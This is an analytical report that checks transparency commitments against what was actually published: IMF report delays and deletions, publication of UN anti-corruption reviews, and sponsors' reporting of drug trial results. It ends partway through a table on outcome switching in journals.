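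The list of lags for 2023 allows a more direct check of whether consent causes delay, because members that have opted out must give explicit consent. The 26 reports on members that the IMF names as having opted out had a median lag of 24 days, compared with 7 days for the other 191. Only 35% of the first group appeared within 14 days, compared with 75% of the second. However, the list of opt-outs dates from March 2026, and governments that want to control publication may be the ones that opt out, so the rule itself may not be what slows them down. Opting out also doesn't explain most long delays, since members that had done so accounted for only 28% of those in 2014–22.

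Reports that need several governments' consent also took longer to publish. In 2014–22, the average lag was 21 days for papers covering more than one country and 16 days for those on a single country.

Governments can also publish quickly when they have a reason to. Seven of the ten same-day publications in 2023 concerned Ghana, Sri Lanka, Ukraine and Zambia, all borrowing from the IMF during a debt crisis or a war. Governments published every report solely on loans that year, after an average of 10 days, compared with 16 for stand-alone Article IV reports. The IMF expects borrowers to agree to publication before the report goes to the board. This suggests that governments elsewhere could avoid much of the delay if they wanted to.

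Those involved gave a somewhat different account in surveys for the 2024 review. Among respondents, 54% of national authorities and 47% of the IMF's directors linked delays to discussions over corrections and deletions, while 42% of directors pointed to consent. The IMF's summary describes the discussions over changes as causing significant delay, but the directors' detailed answers were milder. 21% said the discussions had contributed "slightly", 26% said "to some extent", and none said "to a great extent", which 11% chose for consent. Only 19 directors answered, so 11% is two people. The two accounts are compatible, because a government may hold back its consent while it decides whether to ask for changes.

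The IMF's policy papers are a harder problem for the consent explanation. They deal with matters such as its lending rules and need no individual government's agreement, so if consent were the main cause of delay, they should appear sooner than country papers. In 2014–22 they took 26 days on average, against 16 for country papers, and the share published within 14 days had fallen to 61%, from 68% in 2009–12. The IMF attributes the long average to a few papers that took a long time to process. In 2023 policy papers and country papers both averaged 14 days. Late consent probably explains why some countries' reports are published so much later than others, but the IMF can also be slow when it doesn't need a country's consent.

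The IMF issued press releases much sooner when its policy required it to. In 2019–22, it issued 91% of its press releases about loans on the day the board met, as required. For Article IV consultations, it preferred to wait for the full report, and it issued 2% of press releases on the day of the meeting, with an average delay of 10 days. Under the 2024 rules, a press release on an Article IV report should appear within two business days, or seven calendar days if the government agrees to publish the report and asks for the extra time.

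### What changes before publication

Most country papers change in some way after they go to the IMF's board and before they are published. In the IMF's figures for 2014–22, how often papers change varies widely between income groups, but the IMF approves requests for changes at nearly the same rate for each group.

| 2014–22 | Advanced economies | Emerging markets | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
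| Papers with deletions* | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| Papers with corrections | 88% | 71% | 37% |
| Correction requests per paper | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Deletion requests approved* | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Correction requests approved | 88% | 86% | 88% |

*Excluding 2020 and 2021, when there were very few requests.

Staff say the gap in corrections has an innocent explanation, because poorer countries borrow more often and their officials are therefore in closer contact with the IMF's economists, who then make fewer mistakes about them. Corrections are also mostly modest. Excluding typing errors, 52% of requests in 2018–22 concerned factual errors and 41% ambiguous wording. Rejected requests give a better idea of what governments would like to change. Of the corrections the IMF rejected in 2023, 49% sought to improve the presentation, and 34% would have extended an argument or introduced new information.

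In 2009–12, after the global financial crisis, 35% of papers on advanced economies had deletions, compared with 24% for emerging markets and 11% for low-income countries. The deleted text was usually about banking, and a quarter of all papers on advanced economies had material on the financial sector removed. Since then, the share for advanced economies has fallen by about two-thirds, and emerging markets have had the most papers with deletions. Publishing a candid sentence about a weak bank could start a run on it or merely embarrass its supervisors, and outsiders can't tell which without reading the deleted text.

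The IMF's own tables contradict its statement that before 2013 advanced economies had "consistently" recorded higher shares of papers with deletions. In 2006–08 the shares were 13% for advanced economies and 22% for emerging markets, and in 2010 they were 14% and 18%. Weighted by the number of papers, the yearly figures for 2009–12 average about 28% and 21%, rather than the headline 35% and 24%. Advanced economies still had the higher share over those four years, but by a smaller margin.

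The figures for 2023 need similar care. The IMF's summary says that 15% of published reports had deletions, with 13% of reports on emerging and developing economies affected and 2% of those on advanced economies. The last two figures must be shares of all 207 reports, because the overall rate could not be higher than the rates for both groups. Two per cent of 207 is four or five reports, and only 39 reports were on advanced economies, so between 10% and 13% of those had deletions, compared with about 16% of the other 168. Readers who take the summary at face value will think that advanced economies hardly ever obtain deletions, when they do so nearly as often as other economies.

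The total for corrections in 2023 is probably wrong as well. According to the summary, 76% of reports had corrections, including 97% of those on advanced economies and 57% of the rest. But these two shares combine to about 65%. The figures for individual regions agree with the 57%, so the total is more likely to be the mistake. If so, the share fell from 74% in 2022 rather than rising slightly as the summary says.

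These percentages also leave out deletions that the IMF itself requires. Since 2022 it has removed some results of its debt analysis from published reports, including its assessment of the near-term risk of a debt crisis, because it considers them too sensitive for markets. Including these deletions, 38% of all reports in 2023 had material removed, as did 67% of reports on advanced economies. The IMF makes these deletions without a government having to ask, so they don't indicate which governments have something to hide. But the public version often lacks a conclusion that the board received.

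### Whether the IMF treats its members alike

Staff found no evident bias in how the IMF decides on requests, based mainly on the similar approval rates. They also re-examined a fifth of the requests from 2019, 2021 and 2022, concentrating on deletions and corrections for ambiguity. About 1% of the ambiguity corrections had broken the rules, compared with 10% in a similar exercise for the 2013 review. Two deletions, about 5% of those in the sample, had also broken the rules. In each of these cases, staff had approved a change they should have refused.

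Reports on richer countries change more, even though approval rates are equal. With 18 requests per paper and 88% approved, a report on an advanced economy gets about 16 corrections, while one on a low-income country gets fewer than three. The extra corrections make reports on richer countries more accurate if they fix real mistakes, and less critical if some of them soften the wording. The IMF's 2009 review found that some changes toned down the message of reports.

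The approval rates also cover only requests that reach the department that decides on them. About 70% of the economists who lead the country teams told the IMF they pass on all or nearly all the requests they receive, and the rest said they filter out those that fall outside the rules. IMF staff acknowledge their figures cannot account for bias at this stage or for differences in the quality of requests.

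About 25 of the 11,502 requests for changes in 2014–22 led to disputes that reached senior management. Management overruled its staff in five of these disputes. All but two of the disputes concerned emerging markets or low-income countries. Refusing a change seldom led a government to withhold a report. In 78% of the cases where governments withheld one, they had requested no changes or had obtained everything they asked for.

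In the 2024 surveys, 37% of directors thought that the IMF applied its policy unevenly, down from 50% in 2013. The complaint was strongest among directors representing emerging markets and low-income countries. Only 4% of the national authorities that replied agreed, but just 39% of those invited had replied. Most of the 22 civil society organisations that answered a separate survey praised the IMF's progress, but some thought that its reports were more candid about some groups of countries than others, or that voluntary publication made it too easy for governments to avoid publishing.

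Counting deletions cannot test their doubts about candour, because an economist who expects trouble over a sentence may never write it. When asked what might limit candour, 48% of the team leaders cited the sensitivity of the subject and 47% cited the need to stay on good terms with the government. Among national authorities, 48% told the IMF that political sensitivities may have led to less candid or watered-down reports. However, 83% of the team leaders said they had felt no pressure from their own management to weaken a message, and 74% said they had felt none from governments or directors.

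### Whether the champions keep their own promises

In the 2024 survey, 95% of the IMF board directors who answered supported the principles of its transparency policy, so stated support does little to distinguish the members that champion openness from the rest. The IMF groups its figures by members' income, and wealthier members are only a rough proxy for those champions.

Advanced economies published every country paper from 2009 to 2023. In 2023 the reports on all G7 members came out within eight days of the board's decision, with Canada's published the same day and the United States' after three days. The reports on China and India took 22 and 28 days. But advanced economies also asked for more corrections before publication than any other group. They made 48% of all requests that year, although they were the subject of only 19% of the country papers.

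A perfect publication rate also doesn't account for reports that were never written. The IMF and the World Bank launched their assessments of national financial systems in 1999, but the United States did not complete its first until 2010, after the financial crisis that began in its mortgage market. Until then, there was no US report that could be counted as unpublished.

The IMF also champions transparency, but it is slower to publish documents about itself. It keeps the minutes of its board meetings closed for five years. The board refused to shorten that period in 2013, and in a 2024 review it again kept its existing time limits for opening archived records. The IMF had planned to hold that review before 2018, but postponed it, first to wait for another delayed review and then because of the pandemic. It published the review's main paper ten days after the board discussed it.

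The statistics come out even more slowly. The board expects them every year and renewed that commitment in 2024. Staff closed the data for 2023 in June 2024 and completed the report on 7 May 2026, more than 22 months later. Nobody else publishes a comparable count of the IMF's deletions and corrections, so outsiders who want to check its performance have to wait for its own report. The errors in the 2023 summary came to light only because the IMF published the detailed tables with it. Those tables cover documents from before the board's November 2024 reforms, so they cannot show whether the new 28-day limit has made governments answer faster.

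## Governments that sign transparency pledges, tracked by outside monitors

The UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) is a treaty with 192 parties. The IMF counts its own publications, but a network of campaign groups called the UNCAC Coalition counts much of what governments publish under the treaty. The network also sponsors a pledge under which governments promise to publish more than the treaty's review process requires. The coalition's figures therefore help to show whether governments that sign the pledge publish more than those that don't.

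### A report that a government can keep to itself

The parties to the convention review each other. According to the UNCAC Coalition's *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*, a government first completes a standard self-assessment. Experts from two other countries, chosen by lot, study it and usually visit the country. With help from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, they then write a report of 80 to 300 pages and an executive summary of 7 to 12 pages. The government has to approve both. The UN always publishes the summary, but it publishes the full report only if the government agrees, and publishing the self-assessment is also optional.

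The UNCAC Coalition's *Transparency Pledge & Guide* reports that a small group of influential countries blocked stronger provisions when governments negotiated the review process. The rules they adopted in 2009 let each country decide whether to publish its full review report. By October 2017, 75 of the 160 countries that had completed their first review, or 47%, had agreed to release the full report.

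The Transparency Pledge applies to the second round of reviews, which began in 2016 and covers corruption prevention and the recovery of stolen assets. Forty-six governments had signed by December 2025. They undertake to:

- publish an updated schedule for their review;
- say which institution or official is coordinating it;
- announce when it is complete and where to find the report;
- promptly post the self-assessment and the full report in a UN language, with the summary in local languages;
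- hold briefings and public debates on the findings;
- publicly support the admission of civil society observers to the convention's subsidiary bodies.

The fourth principle goes furthest beyond the UN's rules. It names the documents and allows no exceptions, but it sets no deadline beyond "promptly." The natural starting point for counting is the completion of the review, and the government under review has a lot of control over its timing.

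### How slow reviews postpone the promise

Under the UN's rules, a review is meant to take six months. No country has met that schedule in the second round, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2025). Completed reviews took 5.3 years on average. The quickest, for Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa, took between a year and 18 months. None of the three has signed the pledge. Honduras, which has signed, took nine years.

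The UN secretariat told campaigners in June 2026 that the delays came mainly from governments submitting their self-assessments late and from slow approval of summaries and reports, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026). A signatory can therefore postpone the due date of its full report without breaking the fourth principle. Ukraine signed in late 2025 and was still drafting its self-assessment the following May, according to *UNCAC implementation and review*, a page from NACP, its anti-corruption agency. Ukraine had no full report to publish, so its report did not count as late.

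Delay also gives governments a reason not to publish at all. Some have told the Coalition they are reluctant to release the documents because these would give an outdated picture of their anti-corruption systems. Their concern is reasonable, since a government may have changed its laws during a review that lasted eight years. But it could publish the report with an account of what it has done since, as the UN's system allows. Australia, Greece, Malta, Mauritius and Slovenia have published such accounts.

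### More reports, but a falling publication rate

The earliest figures below come from the UNCAC Coalition's *Global mapping of anti-corruption progress* (2024), and the latest from its *UNCAC at a glance, three years later* (2025). The Coalition compiles its totals from the UN's country pages and regular contact with officials and campaigners.

| Second-round reviews | Completed | Full report published | Self-assessment published |
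|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 62 | 42 (68%) | 9 (15%) |
| November 2025 | 77 | 48 (62%) | 13 (17%) |
| 9 December 2025 | 83 | 49 (59%) | 14 (17%) |

More countries now publish these documents, which the Coalition welcomes. But the publication rate for full reports fell by nine percentage points in a year, because completed reviews increased by 21 and published reports by only seven. The rate may recover, since governments that had just finished their reviews had little time to publish, but it may not if the more willing governments finished first.

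The publication rate also depends on which states are counted. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, puts the share of states that publish full reports at around 62%. That matches the Coalition's November 2025 figure for completed reviews, but the same 48 reports came from only 25% of the convention's parties. Most of the other parties had not finished their reviews, so 25% is an unfair measure of their willingness to publish, though it describes how much the public can read.

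Outsiders can't be sure how many reviews are complete. The Coalition counted 83 in December 2025, while the UN secretariat counted 131 finished executive summaries in June 2026, with 17 more awaiting approval. Six months of progress probably can't explain the whole gap, and the Coalition warns that its numbers may differ from the official ones. If 131 full reports were due and the number published were still 49, the publication rate would be 37%. The true rate in June was probably higher, since governments may have published more by then.

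### How the Coalition grades signatories

Each autumn the UNCAC Coalition asks signatories what they have done and sorts them into classes. The 2023 edition of its *Global mapping of anti-corruption progress* provides the first column here.

| Signatories | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mostly compliant | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Not compliant yet | 4 | 3 | 4 |
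| Status unknown | 4 | 3 | None listed |
| Not compliant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remainder, mainly partially compliant | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 37 | 39 | 42 |

Brazil, Costa Rica, Morocco and Ukraine signed around the time of the convention's conference in Doha that December, bringing the total to 46 governments.

The trend is favourable, but the grades cover all six principles, not just publication. The Coalition describes the second class as governments that mostly comply with the pledge's "principles and spirit". It gave the United States its top grade in 2024, when a briefing on carrying out the review's recommendations was still planned for the following year. The grades also depend partly on what governments report about themselves, and in 2023 more than half of the signatories had not replied to the Coalition's questions when it published its results.

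The Coalition wants more governments to sign, so it has some interest in showing that the pledge works, but it does name signatories that fall short. In December 2025 these were Afghanistan, where the government that signed in 2021 has since lost power, and Tunisia, which had not supplied information despite repeated requests.

### Signatories compared with other governments

Counting the countries that have published the documents is a more direct test. The Coalition's November 2025 submission lists 13 that had posted both the self-assessment and the full report. Twelve had signed the pledge: Chile, Germany, Italy, Mauritius, Mongolia, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other country, Nigeria, had not signed.

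Comparing signatories with other governments requires knowing how many signatories had completed their reviews. The Coalition's totals do not include that number, but at least five of the 42 governments that had signed by then (Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Liberia and Moldova) had not finished. Signatories could therefore account for at most 37 of the 77 completed reviews, and other governments for at least 40.

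At least 32% of signatories with a completed review (12 in 37) had published both documents, compared with at most 2.5% of the other governments (1 in 40). The gap would be wider if fewer than 37 signatories had completed a review.

The same arithmetic is much less informative for the full report alone. Even if all 37 possible signatories had published theirs, the other 11 of the 48 published reports came from governments that had not signed, and the real number could be much higher. Plenty of governments evidently publish the full report without signing a pledge. Signatories are most clearly ahead on the self-assessment, which few countries publish.

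Several well-known champions of transparency have a good record of publishing. The United States, which hosted the convention's 2023 conference in Atlanta, published both documents. The United Kingdom also published both, along with a joint response to its self-assessment from a critical coalition of British campaign groups. Denmark, which signed in 2024, posted its self-assessment while the reviewers were still writing their report, so a government need not wait for a review to end before publishing.

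Other signatories have a more mixed record. Australia and North Macedonia are missing from the list of 13, although the UNCAC Coalition rates Australia mostly compliant and North Macedonia was the only fully compliant signatory in 2023. North Macedonia released its self-assessment after campaigners requested it, according to the Coalition's *How transparent are countries about their UNCAC implementation?*.

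Mexico signed the pledge but refused repeated requests for its review documents, and the Coalition classed it as non-compliant in 2023 and 2024. A Mexican campaign group eventually obtained the self-assessment through a freedom of information request. In 2025 the government published the full report, and the Coalition upgraded it to partially compliant. Public criticism may have helped, but the reviewers were still finalising the report in 2024, so the government may simply have published it once it was ready.

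### Why the gap does not measure the pledge's effect

Governments choose whether to sign, and those that already publish a lot risk the least by signing. Of the 46 signatories that the UNCAC Coalition's *Transparency Pledge* lists by region, 28 are in Europe and only two, Liberia and Mauritius, are in sub-Saharan Africa. Differences in wealth, administrative capacity or freedom of information law could therefore produce much of the gap between signatories and non-signatories, even if signing had no effect.

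The list of 13 also does not show whether each government published before or after signing, so some may be getting credit for reports that were already public.

Signatories also get more attention from the Coalition, which asks them every year about their progress and publishes the results. Albania's coordinating official asked the Coalition for advice before the reviewers' visit in October 2024 and followed much of it. Poland's official asked the UN to post the country's self-assessment after the Coalition encouraged this. Such help may be one way the pledge works, but the Coalition also contacts governments that haven't signed, and some of the effect may come from the contact itself.

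A fairer test would use the first round of reviews as a baseline. Suppose that 60% of the governments that later signed had published their first full report and 80% published their second, while the rate among other governments rose from 40% to 55%. Signatories would lead by 25 points in the second round, but 20 of those points would have existed before the pledge. Only the other five could be due to signing, and even those might reflect the Coalition's attention. The test would also need to exclude any government that signed after publishing its second report.

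### A British promise that more governments accepted

In December 2023 Lord Ahmad, a British minister, presented a joint statement to the conference in Atlanta. The governments that supported it promised to publish the timeline for their review, the full report, and information on how civil society could take part. They also promised to keep their coordinating official's contact details up to date.

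More than 60 countries have joined this initiative, according to U4, and 39 of them have also signed the Transparency Pledge. More than 20 governments have therefore accepted the British terms but not the Coalition's. The British version is easier to keep because it covers the document that most governments already publish, does not mention the self-assessment that most withhold, and does not require prompt publication.

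Governments kept publication voluntary when they agreed the rules for the next phase of reviews, which will start in 2027, though they could have made it compulsory. The resolution they adopted in Doha in December 2025 only encourages countries to publish their reports "or parts of them". The UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM* points out that it does not mention publishing self-assessments. The resolution's sponsors, many of them advocates of disclosure, included the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Chile and the European Union with all its members.

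That does not prove they wanted a weak rule, since they may have accepted one to get an agreement. The text also brings some improvements. Governments are invited to post the dates of reviewers' visits in advance, and the secretariat is asked to compile them, which would help outsiders follow reviews as they happen. But a government that publishes its own report gives up only its own secrecy, while a binding rule would also have applied to governments that prefer to keep their reports secret.

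### What governments release when someone asks

Since 2023 the Coalition and its partners have sent freedom of information requests to governments in 46 countries. By December 2025 they had obtained 27 official review documents that had not been public before. Governments in 15 countries did not respond. Of the 31 that did, only five released everything they held on one or both rounds.

Some signatories released documents quickly. Poland's foreign ministry took seven working days to release its self-assessments from both rounds and a draft of the second full report. Spain, also a signatory, refused part of a request, and the campaign group Access Info Europe went to court. The court found no grounds for keeping a self-assessment confidential and ruled that its release was in the public interest. A 2026 edition of the UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation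 reviews* reports that the government had not complied by December 2025 but later put the document on its transparency portal.

These requests can help show why a government did not publish a document, which publication counts cannot. A government that releases a document within days of a request probably had no strong objection to publishing it and may never have got round to it. Lack of staff time is a poor explanation when a government goes to court to withhold a document.

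### Trade papers, climate reports and government algorithms

The World Trade Organization (WTO) relies less on its members' consent. Under its General Council's May 2002 decision on circulating and derestricting documents, official papers are public unless an exception applies. A member may restrict a paper it submits, but the restriction normally ends when the relevant WTO body first considers the paper or after 60 days, whichever comes first. The member can extend the restriction for 30 days at a time by making a new request each time. If it forgets, the paper becomes public, rather than staying secret as it would in a corruption review.

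In 2023, 39 WTO members proposed releasing documents more widely. The 2002 decision already lets each member submit its own papers without restriction, so these members can do so without anyone else's agreement. If they are committed to openness, they should have restricted a smaller share of their own papers since 2023 than other members have.

UN climate reporting is a less suitable test of voluntary promises, because some of the duties are binding. Romain Weikmans and Aarti Gupta developed "Transparency Adherence Indices" in 2021 to score how far countries meet the UN's reporting requirements. South Africa has supported climate reporting but scores low on adherence. This may not mean it broke its word, because a government has to collect data from across its economy to report on emissions, whereas it only has to agree to publication once a corruption review is finished. South Africa was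 also among the three fastest countries to complete a corruption review, so its climate score is a poor guide to its overall openness.

Nobody knows how many records are due on the United Kingdom's register of algorithms. Public bodies describe their algorithmic tools using the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021. In February 2024 the government said it would make the standard a requirement for central departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 records that January.

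There is no complete public list of tools to check the 33 records against, so a department can leave a tool off the register without outsiders noticing. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found in an autumn 2023 survey that 37% of the 87 public bodies that replied had deployed artificial intelligence. That is about 32 bodies, so 33 records would amount to roughly one each. Some bodies use several tools, which suggests that records were missing. The comparison can't show how many, because the standard does not cover every use of AI and also covers some algorithms that are not AI.

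### What a published report may leave out

Corruption reviews are easier to track, because outsiders know that each one should produce a report. But a count of published reports doesn't show whether they are candid. *Missing in action*, a December 2025 study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law for Transparency International, compared the reviews' coverage of civil society with the findings of UN human rights bodies. The two clearly differed in 86% of the cases it examined. According to the institute's page on the study, the reviews leave out attacks on civil society and the use of laws that restrict it.

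Some difference is expected because the two sets of bodies have different jobs. But a government could publish such a report promptly and in full, and earn credit for openness, without telling readers much about how it treats its critics. Claims about participation have a similar problem. The UN reports that 95% of reviewers' visits involve people from outside government, but U4 notes that these can include businesses, journalists and academics, and that the UN does not give the number of civil society groups.

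Campaign groups write their own reports to fill some of these gaps. The Coalition had supported about 50 by November 2025, mostly on countries that receive development aid, because donors provide almost no money for such work in richer countries. Only eight covered countries in Europe, where most of the pledge's signatories are.

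## Company promises to publish drug trial results, counted trial by trial

Campaigners and UN officials disagreed widely on how many corruption reviews governments had finished, so nobody could say exactly how many reports were due. Clinical trials largely avoid this problem because the sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) should enter each trial in a public register before its results are known. The entry lists the outcomes the researchers plan to measure and gives a completion date, from which outsiders can work out when the results are due.

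*Rationale for WHO's New Position Calling for Prompt Reporting and Public Disclosure*, which explains a 2015 statement by the World Health Organization (WHO), reaffirms that trials should be registered before the first patient receives the treatment. Otherwise, a sponsor could wait for the result and leave its failures off the register. Advance registration also addresses the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, where a party can withhold bad news because outsiders don't know whether it has any news to disclose. A sponsor whose registered trial has passed its completion date can rarely claim that it has nothing to report.

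The register still has gaps. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, and researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

### What companies and funders promised

The American and European drug industry associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, set out their members' promises in July 2013. Under PhRMA's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, companies would share data on individual patients with qualified researchers who asked for it. They would also publish synopses of their clinical study reports, the long documents they write for regulators on each trial, and submit the results of at least all large, late-stage (phase 3) trials to a journal.

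The principles are voluntary and give companies a lot of discretion. Synopses are due "within a reasonable period of time" after regulators approve a medicine, so a company that abandons a drug before approval doesn't have to release any. The results of earlier-stage trials mostly need only be "considered for publication", so a company can decide against publishing them and still comply. Companies may also turn down requests for data from competitors. Doshi (2013), in *EFPIA-PhRMA’s principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood*, complained a month later that people were exaggerating how progressive the principles were.

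RAPS's *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency* described the announcement as an "about-face". Observers had thought both associations opposed a European proposal to release trial data, and documents leaked that week revealed plans to lobby patient groups against it. The timing fits a pledge meant to head off regulation, but does not prove that motive. A decade later, *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* said companies still had significant room to share more.

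Research funders, including the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC), made a firmer promise in 2017, in a joint statement organized by WHO. They promised to require that the trials they support be registered in advance and that summary results be posted within 12 months of completion. The industry's principles have no such trigger or deadline. But funders do not usually run the trials they pay for, so they depend on other people to fulfill the promise, as the IMF depends on its member governments.

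### What companies wrote in their own policies

Goldacre, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical companies’ policies on access to trial data, results, and methods*, audited the public policies of 42 drug companies as they stood in April 2016. At least three researchers coded each company's promises independently and then agreed on a final version. The researchers did not check whether the companies had kept their promises.

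Among 23 of the largest companies, 21 promised to register all their trials and 22 promised to share summary results. But the policies often gave no timeline, and only six covered trials of unlicensed medicines and unapproved uses. Only two companies had an audit of whether they kept their promise to register trials. Some promises were also weakly worded. Merck Serono said that all its trials in patients would "be considered" for publication, and Purdue promised the results of "many" of its trials.

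The researchers sent each company its scores, and 23 replied. The replies ran to 217 pages and raised more than 300 objections, and the team changed seven of its 1,806 scores as a result. One of the researchers coordinated AllTrials, a campaign for trial transparency, so it is reassuring that companies with a strong incentive to find mistakes found so few. EFPIA (2017) welcomed the attention to transparency.

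Eleven companies replied that they did more than their policies promised. Novo Nordisk, for instance, considered all requests for data but did not publicize this because it did not want to encourage proposals outside its published limits. Judging such a company by its policy alone would be too harsh. Four companies said they would change their policies because of the audit.

Goldacre and colleagues also compared the policies with joint positions that the industry associations had issued in 2005 and 2009. Of the 22 companies that belonged to PhRMA, two fell short of the associations' commitment on registration and three of the commitment on summary results. When the researchers asked whether the joint positions bound members, PhRMA and EFPIA replied that the principles were voluntary and that their boards encouraged companies to follow them. The associations could therefore take credit for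 an industry-wide promise without treating a member's failure to adopt it as a breach.

### Whether the funders' promise reached the trials

Auditing funders is harder, because a funder's policy is weak evidence of what happens in the trials it pays for. *Adoption of World Health Organization Best Practices in Clinical Trial Transparency* assesses European funders' policies against WHO's recommendations, so a funder could do well even if the researchers it funds ignored its policy.

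In *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* (2020), Knowles, Ha and colleagues looked at individual trials funded by the MRC, which they had to identify by combining grant applications, the council's monitoring records and an international register. The MRC had funded all of these trials by January 2017, before it signed the joint statement, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the pledge.

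The closest thing to a test is a count of trials at the thirty UK universities that receive the most MRC funding. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that by October 2020, 1,468 of their trials had passed the deadline without posting summary results on the American register. The study's percentages imply that about 1,634 trials were due, so the universities had posted results for about 10% of them. Twenty-six trials, or 1.6%, met WHO's recommended practice. Posted results took an average of 981 days to appear, not counting trials that had yet to post any.

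These figures probably make the universities look worse than they were. Many of the trials had other funders, and some results may have appeared in journals or other registers. At the California universities, 46% of trials had results in a register, while 69% had a journal article. Researchers there had reported 58% of trials in some form within two years and 81% within five. Still, most of the British universities' trials on the American register had no results there.

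### What a legal duty added

Only four of the British universities' trials were subject to the 2007 American law on reporting. The law requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, within a year of the primary completion date, which is the day researchers last measure the trial's main outcome in a participant.

For a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported results, and a 2015 study found that 13.4% had reported within a year, but both included trials the law did not cover. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled the question by tying coverage to specific fields in the register. It also allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

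In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used those fields to check the whole register in September 2019. They identified 4,209 trials, out of 316,342, whose results were due. They excluded 666 trials that had official permission to delay, and any trial whose entry made it unclear whether the law applied.

Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9%. They had submitted results late for another 964, bringing the publication rate to 63.8%, and had submitted none for the remaining 1,523. The median lag over all due trials, including those still without results, was 424 days, or 59 days past the deadline. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

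DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times those of universities and hospitals, after adjusting for factors such as the sponsor's experience and the type of trial. For example, if a university had a one-in-three chance of reporting a trial on time (odds of 0.5), a comparable company would have about a 61% chance (odds of 1.54).

The companies' lead was much smaller for reporting results at all, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely than other sponsors' to stay missing. Perhaps companies have the staff to meet deadlines and miss them mainly by choice, while universities miss them through disorganisation, but this is a guess because the register does not record sponsors' reasons.

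A sponsor's experience made an even bigger difference. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. This supports the view that much late reporting comes from a lack of staff and routine.

The US government had the worst record of any type of sponsor. It reported 31.4% of its own trials on time, although it had made timely reporting a legal duty for others. That figure is based on only 194 trials.

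### Reminders instead of fines

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the rule. When they asked the FDA about this, an official replied in May 2018 that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance with the law".

The FDA was still asking for voluntary compliance almost eight years later. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials (FDA, 2026). In its internal analysis, 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the register. The equivalent figure in 2019 was 36%, so reporting may have improved a little, but the two counts used different methods. The FDA also counted late results as reported, so its figure does not show how many sponsors met the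 deadline.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed sponsors for suppressing unfavourable results and said they should publish regardless of the effect on their share price. Share prices cannot explain why universities and government agencies reported on time less often than companies did. The FDA acknowledged that some of the trials in its mailing had public funding.

Reporting improved much more in Europe, where sponsors must post results on the EU's register within 12 months of a trial's completion. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials and found that sponsors had complied for about half. According to *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, the share with results later rose to 84%.

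| Trials counted | Main duty to post results | Share with results on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty UK universities, US register, 2020 | Mostly none in law | About 10% |
| Trials covered by US law, 2019 | Law, with no fines found | 64% |
| Trials very likely covered by US law, 2026 | Law, with reminders | About 70% |
| EU register, 2018 | EU requirement | About 50% |
| EU register, later count | EU requirement | 84% |

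Trials under a legal duty had far more results on the register than the British universities' trials, but the groups differ in too many ways to credit the law with the whole gap. The European improvement is also hard to explain. Goldacre's team built a website that ranks sponsors by compliance with the EU rule, and public embarrassment may have helped. But the team runs a similar website for the American law, and the American rate had stopped rising by 2019.

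These counts also don't show what regular fines would achieve, because none of them covers a period when a regulator imposed any. The best evidence that a sanction works comes from medical journals. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not consider unregistered trials for publication. Goldacre and his colleagues on another project, COMPare, regard this as the main reason more researchers began to register their trials. Journals could easily apply the penalty, and it denied researchers the publication they wanted. Although it had no legal force, it may have had more effect than a legal fine that nobody collects.

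### When published results differ from the plan

Sponsors can publish on time and still mislead readers about what a trial found. Suppose a drug has no effect and researchers test it on 12 independent outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the researchers report only the significant results, the drug will seem to work. Registering the outcomes in advance guards against this only if someone compares the register with the published article.

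Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the outcomes reported with those specified in advance for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that asks authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to declare any change they made after the trial began. The team looked first for a protocol, the detailed plan of a trial, dated before the trial started. If they could not find one, they used the register entry from before the start date. At least three people checked each trial, and checking a trial took between one and seven hours.

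Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) departed from the standard. The articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not labelled as new. The researchers sent the journal a letter for publication whenever they found a discrepancy, and followed the letters for a year.

| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
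|---|---|---|---|---|
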